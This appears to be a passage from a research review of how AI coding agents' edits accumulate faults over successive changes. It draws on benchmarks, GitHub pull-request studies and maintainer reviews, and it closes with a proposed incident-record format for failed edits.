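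Instructions in SWE-Maintain have a median length of 24 words, compared with 493 for each request in BOBA-BENCH. This brevity may help explain why no system solved more than 56% of the later tasks even when starting from the developers' code, and why two thirds of the later tasks began with earlier tests already failing. About a quarter of those starting points had failures involving missing names or mismatched inputs, which an agent can't always infer from such short instructions. When Pan and colleagues counted only cases where the code ran but behaved incorrectly, starting from the agent's own code still lowered success on the new task by 4.4 points.

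All three benchmarks use only Python, and many of the projects are small. Half of those in BOBA-BENCH start with fewer than about 425 lines of code. Larger projects can have more dependencies between distant parts of the code, and in a compiled language the compiler would catch some broken calls.

The evidence that unnoticed failures do harm is strong because it comes from two studies with different designs. The evidence that code quality matters less is good for short sequences but weak for projects that agents maintain for years. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of agents' code that made the next task harder and found none, but they had only 36 cases in which an agent failed when starting from its own working code and succeeded when starting from the developers' code. SWE-Maintain covers only three tasks. The comparison in BOBA-BENCH extends to at most 14 earlier requests, and the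 estimates at that length are imprecise.

### Chains of edits in buildings, CAD and workbooks

None of the editing benchmarks described here for building models, parametric CAD or workbooks includes a comparable test. Nithyanantham and colleagues list multi-step edits to building models as future work, and Sun and Sha list sequences of dependent CAD edits. Each task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* consists of one instruction and one workbook.

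*EditHero* (2026), the closest test to CAD, covers long sequences of edits to the parts of 3D objects. A program builds each sequence, so every stage has a correct version for comparison, and each method edits its own previous output. A similar test for parametric CAD would also have to check whether the constraints still hold.

*MT-Web2Code* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on web pages, using the same kind of paired comparison as SWE-Maintain. Quality stayed about the same from one edit to the next when every edit started from a correct page, but fell substantially when agents continued from their own pages.

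*ChartEditBench* (2026) found that models' chart-editing scores fell with every edit in a series of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 2.46 to 1.97, and a much smaller model, InternVL3-1B, from 1.62 to 1.09. The models kept following instructions about as well as before, but the charts looked steadily worse.

The broadest test is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), in which 19 models edited text-based files from 52 fields, including code, music notation and descriptions of 3D objects. After 20 interactions, three of the strongest models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content through infrequent but severe errors.

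These results make it likely that faults also build up in buildings, CAD models and workbooks, although they don't show how fast. The finding that working code from an agent is a good base for later edits may not apply to these designs. A workbook with a formula replaced by a typed value, or a CAD model that has lost a constraint, can pass every check of its current values or shape and still cause a later edit to go wrong.

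In a long sequence, the checks can also overlook errors left by earlier edits. The checking sequence described earlier reports only violations that are new since the last snapshot. If a half-metre gap between two walls goes uncorrected after one edit, the snapshot for the next edit will include it, and the software will treat it as an old problem from then on. Anyone planning a series of edits should therefore also compare the model with the version from before the first edit.

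## Failure records from real use

The best public record of AI edits outside benchmarks comes from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. Most of the studies below draw on the same collection, AIDev, so their results are not independent. Most of the pull requests in AIDev date from December 2024 to October 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

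### What acceptance rates measure

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them, with rates ranging from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. They merged documentation changes most often (84%) and bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%) least often. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, touch more files and fail more of the project's automated checks.

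The researchers also read 562 rejected pull requests. In 228 of them, no person had engaged with the proposal, and 142 more duplicated other work. Only 133 (24%) were rejected because of the code itself, mostly for failed builds or tests.

The same edit can be closed without merging in one pull request and merged in another. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which the agent Devin deleted two lines that put duplicate results into a prompt. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request deleting the same two lines and merged it 14 minutes later.

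Merging is weak evidence of quality too. People who run Codex usually open its pull requests from their own accounts, and they merged 81% of the accepted Codex performance fixes themselves. Acceptance rates for agents and developers also vary widely between studies. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for people, while Qi and colleagues found 41% and 80% in five projects. Those five projects merged about 95% of both groups' pull requests that someone other than the author had approved.

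### Fixes that span several files

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. The acceptance rate was 62% for fixes that changed at most one production file, 57% for those that changed two, and 51% for those that changed three or more.

Rebuilt output or a formatting change can make a one-file fix seem to span several files, so the researchers read all 721 fixes that touched at least two production files. In 81% of these, the files changed together for one purpose. In 11%, the extra files were noise, and in 7% the fix was mixed with unrelated work.

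Maintainers accepted 53% of the coordinated fixes and 60% of the other fixes. The gap was concentrated in programming languages, data systems and build tools, where they accepted 37% of coordinated fixes and 56% of others. In content projects, libraries and server software, coordinated fixes were accepted about as often as other fixes. Lower acceptance doesn't prove that coordinated fixes broke more, since a change across several files is also harder to review.

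### Faults in fixes that projects had merged

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes to look for actual breakage. They generated tests for the changed lines and compared the code's behaviour before and after each fix. Fourteen fixes changed behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. The fixes' own tests included none of these inputs. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to build and run, so the rate may not hold for other fixes.

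One of the fixes, in the Java library java-util, replaced a scan through a map's keys with a binary search. The search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but it missed a key when keys had been inserted in descending order. Unlike a scan, a binary search needs its keys in a particular order, so the new code depended on how other code had stored them. The project later fixed the fault.

In a permissions library called rbac, a user's role can inherit permissions from a parent role. After the agent's edit, a failed condition on the child role could hide a permission that the parent granted. In the mochi compiler, a fix made one kind of database join produce text instead of a number. The researchers found these faults by testing, so the cases don't show how much the faults harmed users.

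### Why maintainers reject patches that pass the tests

The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

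METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Reviewers who rejected a patch chose among three main reasons: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's standards. The first two concern the code's behaviour, and the third mostly concerns style. The Decoder reports that many rejections came from functional errors.

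Claude 4 Opus hardly raised patch acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those from the Anthropic models.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' automated checks, which might have exposed more broken code.

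Records of real rejections are less complete. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 10.5% of rejections were for new bugs or broken interfaces and 3.7% were for style. Qi and colleagues attribute 8% of the 480 rejections of performance fixes to regressions or incorrect code and 6% to the design, but 61% had no stated reason. They also cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 closed pull requests by agents and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

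Some edits are rejected because they duplicate part of the existing design, rather than for broken behaviour or style. In the GitButler project, Copilot added a service that stored users' names and emails to avoid repeated lookups. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache.

### Later fixes, reverts and rework

Four studies followed or compared changes by agents and developers, each with a different measure.

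- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for a later pull request that repaired the merged one within 30 days. The repair had to edit at least one of the same files, and an AI judge checked that it fixed that particular change.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for a commit within 90 days that edited the pull request's most-changed file and whose message described a revert, meaning that it undid earlier work.
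- Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared Python files before and after each edit for changes that could break callers, such as a renamed function.
- Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked whether later commits changed or deleted the lines that a pull request had added.

| Measure | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a later fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
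| Merged pull requests with a later revert | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| File edits with a potentially breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |
| Added lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that agents' changes need more repair. Within the same projects, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

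The revert rates are probably too high, because Kraishan's method can count a commit that undid some other change to the same file. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) matched each revert to the title or number of the original pull request and found 17 reverts within 30 days among 5,878 merges (0.3%). That stricter method misses reverts with unrelated titles.

Agents made potentially breaking changes less often than developers overall, but more often in refactoring (6.72% compared with 4.36%) and routine maintenance (9.35% compared with 4.95%). This fits the benchmark results in which agents missed call sites during refactoring. However, the tool Ferdous and colleagues built to count these changes doesn't check whether any code uses the changed function, and it also counts deliberate breaks.

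Reported rework rates depend heavily on the method of analysis. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 reanalyses of its data. In nearly all of them, code from Copilot and similar supervised agents lasted about as long as developers' code or longer. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than developers' code. Only three did after allowing for lines in the same project that change together. By contrast, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that new files from agents were first modified after a median of 0.88 days, compared with 23 days for new files from developers.

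Code can be edited later even if nothing was wrong with it. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, bug fixes made up about a third of the commits that changed either group's code.

Developers' own changes also cause many faults. In the study cited by Turver, earlier changes had introduced more than half of the errors. Chen and Shang (2017), cited by Qi and colleagues, found a significant slowdown in 19.6% of code changes to Hadoop, a data-processing system, and 67.4% of those to RxJava, a Java library. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged agent fixes, and three were slower. The agents' figure isn't directly comparable with the developers' figures, because the agents' fixes were all meant to improve speed and the sample was small.

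### Why failures in connected code go uncounted

Suppose a developer at the online shop fixes the invoice code that broke when an agent changed `discount`. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would not count this fix because it is in a different file from the agent's change. Kraishan's search covers only the file that the agent changed most, so it would miss the fix too. The agent's lines in `discount` stay unchanged, so they would count as surviving code in a survival study.

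Methods that trace a bug to its author can identify the wrong author for a similar reason. For each bug that a person fixed, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict. In the shop, this method would attribute the bug to whoever last edited the invoice file, even if that edit was correct. The method also leaves out bugs that agents fix. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 69.6% of the verified repairs to agents' merged changes came from the same agent that had made the change.

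Some faults also take longer to appear than the 30 or 90 days these studies cover. One merged fix that Qi and colleagues tested crashes only when a program registers its 32nd type of component. Another stops limiting some clients' requests once more than 1,024 clients are active. A small project might not reach either number for years.

Reviewers may not look far enough to catch such faults earlier. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. When people do comment, they mostly discuss the change itself. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The software used to detect these references missed many of them, so the true share is probably higher. The pattern was similar for developers' pull requests.

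It is often unclear whether an AI made an edit. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, only about 7% of the pull requests from a group of Claude users named Claude during the main study period, and the researchers could not tell whether an agent had written the others. Work labelled as an agent's can also be partly or wholly a person's. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests labelled as agents' work. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67.1%, agents and people had both contributed in 21.8%, people had made all of them in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear.

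All these studies cover code, where GitHub keeps a public history of each change. Companies seldom publish successive versions of their building models, CAD parts or financial workbooks, so outsiders can't calculate similar rates for them. The rates for code are a poor substitute, because design files and workbooks often lack automated tests that would show when an edit to one part breaks another.

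### What a useful incident record would contain

A record of a failed edit should let readers trace the fault from the request to the dependent part that broke. The table shows a possible record for the shop, supposing a customer noticed the wrong price after 40 days.

| Entry | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Request and versions | "Return the discount as a fraction", with the code before and after |
| Author of each edit | The agent and model that changed `discount`, and the developer who approved it |
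| Broken constraint | The invoice code needs a percentage because it subtracts the discount from 100 |
| Link between the parts | A call from the invoice code to `discount`, which a search could have found |
| Checks before the merge | The tests for `discount` passed, and no test covered invoices |
| Discovery | A customer complained after 40 days |
| Harm | The number of orders with the wrong price and the total overcharged |
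| Repair | One line in the invoice file, with a reference to the edit that caused the fault |

The reference in the last row matters most for counting because it links a repair in one file to its cause in another. A building model could use the permanent identifiers of the wall and the room in the same way. If a fault came from an assumption nobody had written down, the record should include that fact.

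Organisations would also need to log edits that caused no known fault, because ten broken invoices after 100 edits is a much higher failure rate than ten after 100,000. If the log also covers developers' edits, an organisation can compare them with AI edits on similar tasks and over the same length of time.
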